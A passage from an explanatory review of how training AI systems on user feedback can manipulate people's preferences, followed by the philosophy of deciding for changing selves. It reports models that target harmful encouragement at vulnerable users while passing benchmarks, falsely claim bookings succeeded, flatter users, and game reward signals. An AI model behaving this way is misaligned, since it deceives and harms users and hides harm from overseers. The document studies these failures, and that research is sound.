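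They also tested what happens when most users rate sensibly, by reducing the share who rewarded harmful encouragement in the therapy conversations to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions made these users sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also occurred with other cues.

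One would expect the score to encourage targeting, because treating the two groups differently earns good ratings from both. Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% such users scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training, the first of two remedies they tried. Harmful behaviour fell little, even when this data made up 75% of the training data. The model's benchmark scores improved, which made the model seem safer than it was.

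They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. The judge was much better at recognising blatant encouragement than this kind of steering. Even in the therapy and political conversations, where it removed most of the harmful examples, training on the borderline ones that remained could produce a harmful model.

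Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems. Longer conversations, of up to ten steps, did not make the behaviour significantly worse, but training was unstable at that length, so the result may not hold for better algorithms. The experiments also cannot show how many real people would reward such replies, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate them. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough to produce the behaviour. That seems right if the model can identify those users, which is easier when a chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

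### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

Sycophancy earns approval by affirming views that people already hold, so it doesn't have to change anyone's preferences. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that it can make other people's company less satisfying. Researchers can measure sycophancy in real models at each stage of training.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. In the idealised version of this training, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(*k* · *r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *k* is the strength of the training. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(*k* · *r*) than replies that correct the user.

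Suppose agreeing with a false belief earns 1, correcting it earns 0, and *k* is 1. Training then raises a model's rate of agreement from 50% to about 73%, but from 1% to less than 3%, so it has little effect on a model that almost never agreed to begin with. Shapira and colleagues attribute the gap in rewards to human raters who favour agreement, an explanation that depends on whether raters do.

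*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak tendency for raters to prefer the more agreeable of two replies. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices released by Anthropic, they preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was 8.6 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. Ratings can therefore reward flattery, but how much they do depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

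Some sycophancy appears before any training on ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data matters more than users' preferences. But larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so ratings may have had an indirect influence.

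Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that the term "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models without any later training shifted toward an answer suggested in the question, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Dropping a correct answer when the user merely objected was largely absent from these models, but every model with later training did it.

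Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models without later training gave in to objections in 59% to 78% of cases. Differences between the tests may explain part of the conflict, since Yang and colleagues' objections escalated to include justifications and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' plain objection gave no reason. On balance, training on ratings looks like one cause of sycophancy among several. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which describes how training amplifies a tendency the model already has.

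### What companies have seen in products

The documented cases from products show what training on users' reactions did to the systems. They do not show whether it changed the users.

The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

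The standard checks missed the problem. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. So the company released it, then began withdrawing it within days. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could reduce flattery that people soon regret, but it would not obviously help Alice, who ended up sincerely content.

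*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment. Meta trained a model partly to earn the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply, and compared versions of the model on randomly assigned users. The version with the most weight on these reactions received 28% more of them, though they remained rare, at roughly 1.3 per thousand messages. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16% and its tone became more cheerful. It also began to end conversations unnecessarily, because people often give hearts when they say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

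Heart reactions increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. In these conversations, a system might plausibly affect what people want from others, but the experiment did not measure preferences.

Coding assistants are a more reassuring example. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses as often as every five hours. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The developers found and corrected both problems.

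Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get things done. This is convincing for code, since programmers can see whether it works, but less so for advice about a relationship or a diet. People may not discover for years that such advice was bad, and the advice may have changed how they judge it.

Ratings from real users give some reason for concern about such conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

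In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score. A developer who trained on either signal could therefore unintentionally reward the behaviour. But the ratings don't show whether users were misled or simply wanted someone else to decide, and Sharma and colleagues leave both explanations open.

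## Should an AI serve a person's earlier, present or later preferences?

Even if developers could measure preferences perfectly and train a system to pursue any objective, they would still have to specify one. "Satisfy Alice's preferences" is too vague if Alice wants different things in March and in June. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem and used it to compare eight objectives. Each one either encourages objectionable influence in some situations or permits the system to do very little.

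### A model in which the person can change

Researchers commonly model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the system, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. The dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds states that the person can be in. Carroll and colleagues call these cognitive states, written θ, because they cover everything that affects a person's evaluations, including moods and beliefs. Each θ has its own reward function. The system's action affects the next state of the world and the person's next θ. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than it would be under the inaction policy.

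One event can therefore have several scores. Tonight's burger might score badly under the preferences Alice had when she asked for help with her diet, but well under the ones she has as she orders it. The model includes both scores but does not specify which one should count.

Sometimes one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, and the system can follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. Whatever the system does then, at least one possible version of the person would rank another policy higher.

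### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob strongly dislikes conspiracy theories at first. At each step, a system can either show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he believes in them at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook.

The original Bob gives −100 to a step at which the system shows him conspiracy theories and +10 to one at which it does nothing. The converted Bob gives +100 and −100. Each applies his scores to every step, so the original Bob objects to conspiracy theories even in a future where he would enjoy them. Over ten steps, the totals are:

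| Whose scores count | System does nothing | System always shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original Bob's | +100 | −1,000 |
| The converted Bob's | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Those of Bob as he is at each step | +100 | +800 |

The two Bobs rank the policies in opposite ways, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. In the last row, the first step scores −100 because Bob has not yet changed, and the other nine score +100 each. With only two steps, converting him would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20, but with three or more steps, converting him scores higher.

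Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to a different story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores the nudge at −100, and energised Diana scores it at +100. Here many people would side with energised Diana, whose preferences the AI has changed. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula based only on the scores can justify both protecting Bob and nudging Diana. Whoever chooses the objective needs information the model leaves out, such as whether the system misled the person.

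A single reward function that treats Bob's outlook as one more fact about the world would still have to score showing conspiracy theories to a converted Bob. Using the converted Bob's own score gives the last row of the table. Using any other score means somebody has chosen between Bob's preferences before and after his conversion.

### Eight objectives

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man named Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will dislike the life and rate every step of it −10.

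In the formulas below, θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, θₜ is their state at step *t*, and θₙ is their state at the end. The term *r*ₜ(θ) is the score the person would give step *t* if they were in state θ, and Σ is the sum over all steps. When outcomes are uncertain, the system maximises the expected value.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Best policy for the original Bob | Best policy for the ambitious Derek |
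| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ) | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₙ) | Convert him | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step |
| Initial reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ₀) | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ), averaged over the θ he would probably have had at step *t* under inaction | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
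| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ), using only policies that do not influence him | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | *r*ₜ(θₜ), one step at a time | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ′), for one chosen θ′ | Depends on θ′ | Depends on θ′ |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

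Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through each moment scores it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this objective, since a click reflects what the user wants at the time. But the system can raise the total reward by changing what the person wants.

Adding up a person's scores over time can favor influencing them even when every version of the person objects. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original self gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while the changed self gives 25 and 20, so both selves prefer inaction. Over ten steps, inaction totals 50, but influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the last totals 185, because the changed self gives both options higher scores.

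Final reward lets a person's last self judge the whole course of events, which seems sensible because people often understand their choices better afterwards. But the earlier selves then have no say, and the system gains by producing a final self who approves. Converting Bob is best even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob gives it +100. In Derek's case, the assistant stops pushing at the last step, presumably so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of his years as a poet.

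Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to ordinary chatbot training, where an answer can persuade annotators before they judge it. The comparison is loose because it treats every piece of text as a step that might change the annotator.

### Fixed and moving targets

Real-time reward gives an assistant a target that changes whenever the person's preferences do. If Alice becomes a vegetarian, her assistant stops ordering chicken. This respects her freedom to change her mind, although the assistant has to keep observing her to find out what she wants now. The assistant, or anyone else who can change her mind, can also change the target.

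Under initial reward, the assistant's target stays fixed at what the person wanted when the developers measured it. Later preferences don't affect its score, so the hope is that it will have no reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues show two ways this goes wrong.

A system that optimises for people's initial preferences can hold them to preferences they would have outgrown, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. A chatbot that maximises his initial reward would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories at the start, the best policy under his initial preferences would keep showing them to him, and would convert him back if he lost his belief. Measuring preferences again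 every few months may not solve the problem, because Bob would still be a believer and would ask for more conspiracy theories.

In Derek's example, the assistant pushes him into poetry because his initial self wants that life, and the life changes him into someone who hates it. Every policy that is best under initial reward influences him, even though the objective attaches no value to the change itself. The assistant would keep encouraging him however miserable he became. Changing his scores as an unhappy poet from −10 to −1,000 would make no difference, because the formula doesn't include them.

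Some people would say the assistant is right because Derek's ambition already allowed for unhappiness, and people do choose hard lives for their work. That defence is plausible for the decision to begin, but much weaker once Derek has tried the life and wants to stop.

Natural-shifts reward is a compromise that serves the preferences a person would have had at each point in time without the system. This avoids holding people to their earlier preferences, but it also gives up on helping them develop further than they would have alone. It doesn't help Derek, who would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. "Natural" preferences are also shaped by outside influences. Even without an assistant, Alice's preferences would reflect the burger advertisements she saw.

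With privileged reward, developers pick the cognitive state they consider the best judge, such as a well-informed and calm one, and use its scores throughout. The results may be good if they pick well, but developers would have to decide which preferences the AI should serve and defend that choice for every user and subject. Even if they choose well, the AI can still influence the person away from the chosen state, as it does if they choose the ambitious Derek.

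### Ruling out influence

Constrained real-time reward forbids any policy that alters how the person's preferences develop. Within that limit, the system does whatever pleases the person at each step. The constraint protects Bob and Derek, but it also stops the system from getting Diana to exercise. Tutoring and therapy chatbots are meant to change people, so the constraint would forbid much of what makes them useful. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is inaction.

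Myopic reward makes the system ignore everything after the current step, which removes some of its reasons to influence people, but not all. The system doesn't show the original Bob conspiracy theories, because that would score −100 immediately. But it keeps showing them to a Bob who already believes them, and it favours clickbait, which gets a good reaction now but disappoints readers later.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence when every possible self judges it at least as good as inaction. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that none of the others is better for one self without being worse for another.

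Under this rule, the system may not show Bob even one conspiracy theory, because the original Bob's total for ten steps would fall from 100 to −10, leaving him worse off than if the system did not exist. The rule doesn't require making one self lose so that another can gain, or deciding which self is the real one.

The ParetoUD rule can permit influence. In one example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to encourage either career, but gives no reason to prefer one.

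Such agreement is probably rare, because every self the system could produce has a veto, including selves that no sensible policy would produce. An assistant could encourage Alice to eat salad only if every possible Alice agreed, even one it might have turned against all health advice. A more persuasive system can produce more versions of a person, so it would need more of them to agree. In Diana's case too, the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

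Kanwal and Tran also expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in many real situations, but they overstate this when they say that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction always passes the test of unambiguous desirability, but in Taylor's case it fails Pareto efficiency because every self prefers either career to staying stuck. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too cautious. If it leaves a system nothing useful to do, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

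### What the conclusion rests on

The examples have only two or three cognitive states each, so they show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also judged by intuition which policies were acceptable, and they say that readers may disagree. A supporter of real-time reward could reply that, if the scores are right, converting Bob really is best.

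They also did not prove that every possible objective fails. They briefly considered applying rules for combining different people's preferences to one person's selves at different times, but these rules did not seem to handle influence better. They concluded that a definitive answer may not exist, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

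The model also assumes that the system knows every reward function the person might have and how each action would change the person. Real developers would have to estimate all this, but the simplification strengthens their argument because the two Bobs disagree even when the system has perfect knowledge.

The inaction policy causes more trouble. Researchers studying social media feeds have used several baselines, including a chronological feed, random posts, a different recommender and no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. ParetoUD depends heavily on this choice. A new feed might be better than random posts according to every self but worse than no platform according to some, so the company could make its feed pass by choosing random posts as the baseline.

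Several objectives also require scores to be comparable before and after a person's preferences change. Suppose the converted Bob gave scores a tenth as large, +10 and −10. He would rank the policies as before, but always showing him conspiracy theories would now total −10 over ten steps, against 100 for doing nothing. The policy that maximizes real-time reward would therefore change from showing him conspiracy theories to doing nothing.

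Asking each Bob how strongly he feels does not put their scores on a common scale. The original Bob could block his conversion by changing −100 to −1,000, the converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and this could continue indefinitely. Final reward has a similar problem because it compares outcomes scored by different final selves.

ParetoUD avoids the problem because it compares each self's score for one policy only with that self's score for another. Normative ambiguity does not need a common scale either, only that the two Bobs rank the policies differently. That seems realistic for someone who despises conspiracy theories and might later come to love them.

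### Real changes and noise

A DR-MDP also needs someone to decide when a person's preferences have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) shows how difficult this is even when no AI is influencing anyone. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, the years of life they would gain, their past drinking and how many dependent children they had. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session.

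The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard. AI models were worst at predicting the answers of the least consistent participants. For models trained on each person's own answers, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for these participants than for the most consistent ones.

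Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Treating every fluctuation as a new cognitive state would make ParetoUD even more restrictive, because preferences a participant held only while tired could also rule out an option.

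Assistants that remember their users already have to decide which old preferences still count. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 histories of users' interest in particular categories, drawn from a million records of real engagement. The user kept returning to the category in 77% of these histories, and the interest faded in 13%. The paper recommends that an assistant's memory give fading interests less weight and treat sudden bursts of interest as tentative until later behaviour confirms them.

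That is sensible for music or shopping, but it would fail Alice. If she stops opening salad recipes, her interest has faded in this sense, even though she asked for help because she expected her resolve to weaken. People may also engage less with a category because a recommender has stopped showing it to them, which would make the system's own influence look like a change of taste.

### Adding limits on how people change

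Kanwal and Tran build on the DR-MDP but think it needs more structure. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, which can conflict at a single moment. For example, a person may want a burger and still value their health. Their system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events, subject to limits on how it may change the person. They treat these limits as meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how those preferences may change.

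One limit caps conflict within the person. At each step, the system would measure how strongly the person's layers of preference disagree about which action to take. It would add up these measurements, perhaps giving distant steps less weight, and reject any policy whose total exceeded a set tolerance. Another limit caps how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back from the end. Kanwal and Tran call this reflective endorsement, but their definition requires only that the final self approve, whether or not it has thought carefully.

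The converted Bob and the contented Alice could both pass that second test, for the same reason that final reward fails. The limit on inner conflict might protect Alice if she still valued her health, but not if the assistant had removed that concern completely. Kanwal and Tran also want preference change to be well grounded in fact and free of manipulation, which could rule out what happens to Bob. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how manipulation is defined, and somebody still has to set the tolerances. They present the proposal as a sketch and have not tested it on users.

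Carroll and colleagues agree that explicit meta-preferences would improve their model, which can currently express them only indirectly. Alice expressed a meta-preference when she asked the assistant to refuse her later orders. She then told it to disregard that request, so an assistant that follows meta-preferences would still have to decide whether to follow the earlier or the later one.

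## How should one choose for a self whose values will change?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case much like Alice's. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent. In middle age he loses his ideals, asks her to revoke the document, and says that he releases her from her promise.

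Normally, the person who received a promise can cancel it. Parfit makes an exception when something clouds that person's judgement, as when a smoker who asked a friend to withhold cigarettes later begs for one. But the middle-aged Russian's judgement isn't clouded, so this exception doesn't apply. The promise covered exactly this situation, but that doesn't prevent him from cancelling it either. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells the troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, Parfit thinks they should retreat. So the wife can consider herself bound only if the man now asking is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

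Parfit finds this way of thinking natural. In his view, what matters morally is often how closely a person's memories, character and intentions at one time are connected with those at another, and these connections can weaken over a lifetime. The wife may feel that the young man she married no longer exists, and that only he could have released her. Parfit admits that no fixed criteria determine when a new self begins, so people can abuse the idea, as a bank robber would by blaming this morning's robbery on a past self.

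Alice fits this account less well. If she still cares about her health and merely craves a burger, she resembles the smoker, and her assistant could refuse for that reason without treating her as a new self. If she has stopped caring, she is more like the Russian.

### Do past and future desires count now?

Parfit also asks whether people have reason to act on desires they no longer have or don't have yet. According to a popular theory of rationality, each person should do whatever makes their whole life go best. If a life goes well when the person's desires come true, all those desires should count equally, whenever the person has them.

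Parfit imagines that he has spent fifty years working and paying to save Venice, and that he wants the city saved even if he later stops caring about it. Then he develops a new passion and does stop caring. If all his desires count equally, fifty years of strong desire may outweigh anything he will want in the few years he has left, in which case it would be irrational for him to stop paying. Most people would find that hard to accept. But anyone who says Parfit can ignore the old desire because it is past concedes that timing matters. They then need another reason why desires he doesn't have yet should count as much as his present ones.

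Desires that rest on values create a further difficulty for giving present and future desires equal weight. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a young man who values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Equal weighting would require him to hesitate to sign a petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this is indefensible, because the young man would have to give what he finds worthless as much weight as what he believes in. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because if he knows what he will come to think and believes it will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind.

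The young man might still wonder why his present values should be more reliable than his later ones. Parfit takes this doubt seriously, but argues that it doesn't support giving equal weight only to the values the young man holds at different times in his own life. Many other people are as likely to be right as his future self, so he would have to give weight to their values too.

However, future reasons sometimes seem to matter now. Shemmer argues in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that they can have authority in present deliberation, even though Parfit's account of our intuitions about them is only partly correct. The young man could have some reason to save for his old age even if he despises comfort now.

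### Choosing an experience one cannot imagine

Nagel's young man knows what he will come to value. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people deciding whether to have a first child often do not know this about themselves. Under decision theory, they should assign each possible outcome a value, multiply it by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. Many people try a rough version of this by imagining what life with a child would be like.

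To show why this fails, Paul uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul argues that because she could not have known this beforehand, she could not have known how much she would value it. A childless person is in the same position about parenthood.

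Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they can learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. A transformative experience does both. Before having their first child, people do not know what value to give parenthood, and afterwards they may judge it by different standards.

Paul objects to choosing whether to have children on the basis of what one imagines parenthood would be like. She does not conclude that having children or staying childless is itself irrational. People may have other reasons for their choice, such as wanting to pass on their genes, but the experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh those reasons.

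Paul's alternative is to ask whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) describes life-changing decisions as "the path we take to discovering who we'll become". This lets one choose without forecasting the outcome, but wanting to discover something gives one no way to tell good discoveries from terrible ones. In Paul's own example, Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire, permanently, and every vampire you consult recommends it. Accepting would be a discovery, but to decide whether it was worth the risk, you would still want to know how bad the result might be.

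Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that people can imagine being a parent, and that even if they couldn't, they could rationally rely on what parents tell them about its value. Paul thinks advice is worth having but cannot tell you what the experience will be like for you. The vampires' advice has a further problem, since becoming vampires may have distorted their judgement.

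Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats the missing value as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance she would rate parenthood at 12 and a 30% chance she would rate it at 2. She can calculate her expected rating, which is 9, without knowing what parenthood is like. This seems to repair the calculation. Paul still worries that the choice would be inauthentic, because Ruth would be basing one of the most personal decisions of her life on evidence about how other people turned out.

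### Averaging over selves

Ruth still has to decide whose ratings to use. Pettigrew compares a person to a company whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive and decides for them all. On this view, Ruth should use her present beliefs about what is likely to happen and a weighted average of all her selves' values.

Suppose Ruth now rates childlessness at 10 and parenthood at 4. If she stays childless, her ratings will not change. If she has a child, she will come to rate parenthood at 12. Leave out her past selves, and let *w* be the share of the weight that her present self receives, with the rest going to her future self. Childlessness then scores 10 whatever *w* is, and parenthood scores

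4*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 8*w*.

Parenthood wins only if *w* is below one quarter. If the two selves count equally, it scores 8 and Ruth should stay childless.

Equal weighting is less neutral than it sounds, though, because the result depends on how we divide up Ruth's life. She will probably live for decades after the decision, and if we count those decades as four future selves instead of one, equal weights give parenthood (4 + 4 × 12)/5 = 10.4, and it wins. The method also requires her ratings before and after parenthood to be on a common scale, as real-time reward required for the two Bobs.

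Pettigrew objects to equal weights mainly because they make adapting to bad circumstances too attractive. For example, someone might be able either to campaign against oppression or to learn to approve of it. Her past, present and future selves would each rate the campaign's result at 4. If she adapts, her past and present selves would rate her situation at 2, but her future self, who now approves, would rate it at 9. Campaigning averages 4 and adapting about 4.3, so equal weights favor adapting. Pettigrew calls such advice monstrous in some cases, and thinks that even in milder ones we would accuse the person of selling out.

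Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected with the present one, such as those who share its memories or have similar values. This also limits the influence of extreme future selves. In his example, Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows that in retirement he will want his children to have the money. The more strongly the retired Fernando opposes the donation, the further his values are from the present Fernando's, and the less weight he gets. But this protects the present Fernando only if the weight falls fast enough. If the later self's rating doubles while its weight falls by a third, its contribution to the total still grows.

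Past selves can also have a claim on one's decisions. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide what to do partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew answers with the example of Blandine, who for years gave up time with her friends to study and practise music so that she could make a living as a musician. She has suddenly lost interest in music and wants to become a physicist. Her sacrifices helped her win a university place, so Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for her to give her old ambition some weight, just as a granddaughter might consider the wishes of a grandmother who sacrificed a great deal for her education. He argues that such sacrifices can even create an obligation to do so.

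Before weighing Alice's later wishes, we would need to know whether her values had changed. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. He thinks Bill still has his old values and that fear is tempting him to act against them. Brenda converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she calls for a priest. Her values really have changed. Pettigrew considers inner conflict characteristic of temptation. That would help us interpret Alice's burger order only if she still felt torn about it.

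Pettigrew finds very few rules for setting the weights, and these are closer to moral requirements than rational ones. Ruth can use his method to learn that her decision depends on whether her present self gets more than a quarter of the weight, but she has to choose the weights herself.

### Being glad afterwards

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) looks for an answer that does not need such weights. He considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. They would regret either choice, so asking which one they will approve of does not help them decide. Bykvist argues that a prudent person should consider how they would feel about a life while leading it, so this person should compare how they would feel about marriage when married with how they would feel about single life when single.

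Applied to Ruth, this seems to favour parenthood by 12 to 10, because she gives the rating of 4 when she is not a parent. That is a plausible account of what would turn out best for her, but it is much less plausible as a complete guide to action, because it can also favour coming to approve of oppression if the person would then be satisfied enough.

People often use the simpler argument "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it." Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examined why this seems sensible in some cases and wrong in others. Pettigrew discusses a similar case, in which Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. Almost everyone agrees that she should wait, even though if she conceives now, she will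 love the child she has and be glad she didn't wait.

Parents can reasonably be glad that their children exist, but their gladness depends on loving a particular child. Deborah does not yet have a child to love, so her future gladness gives her no reason to conceive now. For the same reason, a parent's "I'm so glad I had her" may be poor evidence that parenthood would be good for someone else. Harman considers this objection to relying on testimony in her later paper.

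Pettigrew argues that the reasoning ignores what you want now and makes the wrong comparison. It compares how your later self would rate the option you chose with how that same self would rate the one you rejected. He argues that you should instead compare how you would rate each option if you had chosen it. Suppose one pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, while another makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less. You can have the first pill with sorbet or the second with chocolate. If you choose the first, you will wish you had chocolate, but you should still choose it because you will be eating something you love rather than something you hate.

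### Growing into a value

Agnes Callard sees a decision like Ruth's as one step in a longer process, rather than the single leap from one set of values to another that it has seemed so far. Thomason explains why in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name. People who become parents have usually spent time with children, imagined family life and tried to learn about it. Their values may have begun to change well before they decide to go ahead.

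Callard calls it aspiration when a person works to acquire a value they do not yet fully have. An example is someone who takes a music class because they suspect there is more in symphonies than they can hear. They can't yet give the reason a music lover would give, and they may need smaller incentives, such as a good grade or a friend's company, to keep going. Callard holds that they can still act rationally, on what she calls proleptic reasons, which combine something that appeals to them now with the value they hope to understand later.

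Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks how people can make themselves into someone new. Choosing their new values entirely by their old ones seems to give them nothing really new, but choosing any other way seems arbitrary. Aspiration offers a way to avoid both problems, because a music student's grasp of music improves as they work, and they can correct their aim along the way. This account fits learning to love music better than it fits Dracula's offer, which allows no practice.

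Not all gradual change is aspiration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which can transform someone little by little. Neither smiling at a new acquaintance nor having coffee with them transforms anyone, so people may change a great deal without ever having to decide whether to. Aspirants are at least trying to acquire the value, whereas someone whose tastes drift may notice only afterward.

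### Learning to want what one can get

Circumstances can also change people's values by limiting what they can have. A person forms an adaptive preference by adjusting what they want to the options they have. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour as his model. In his account, the adjustment happens without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate effort to be content with less.

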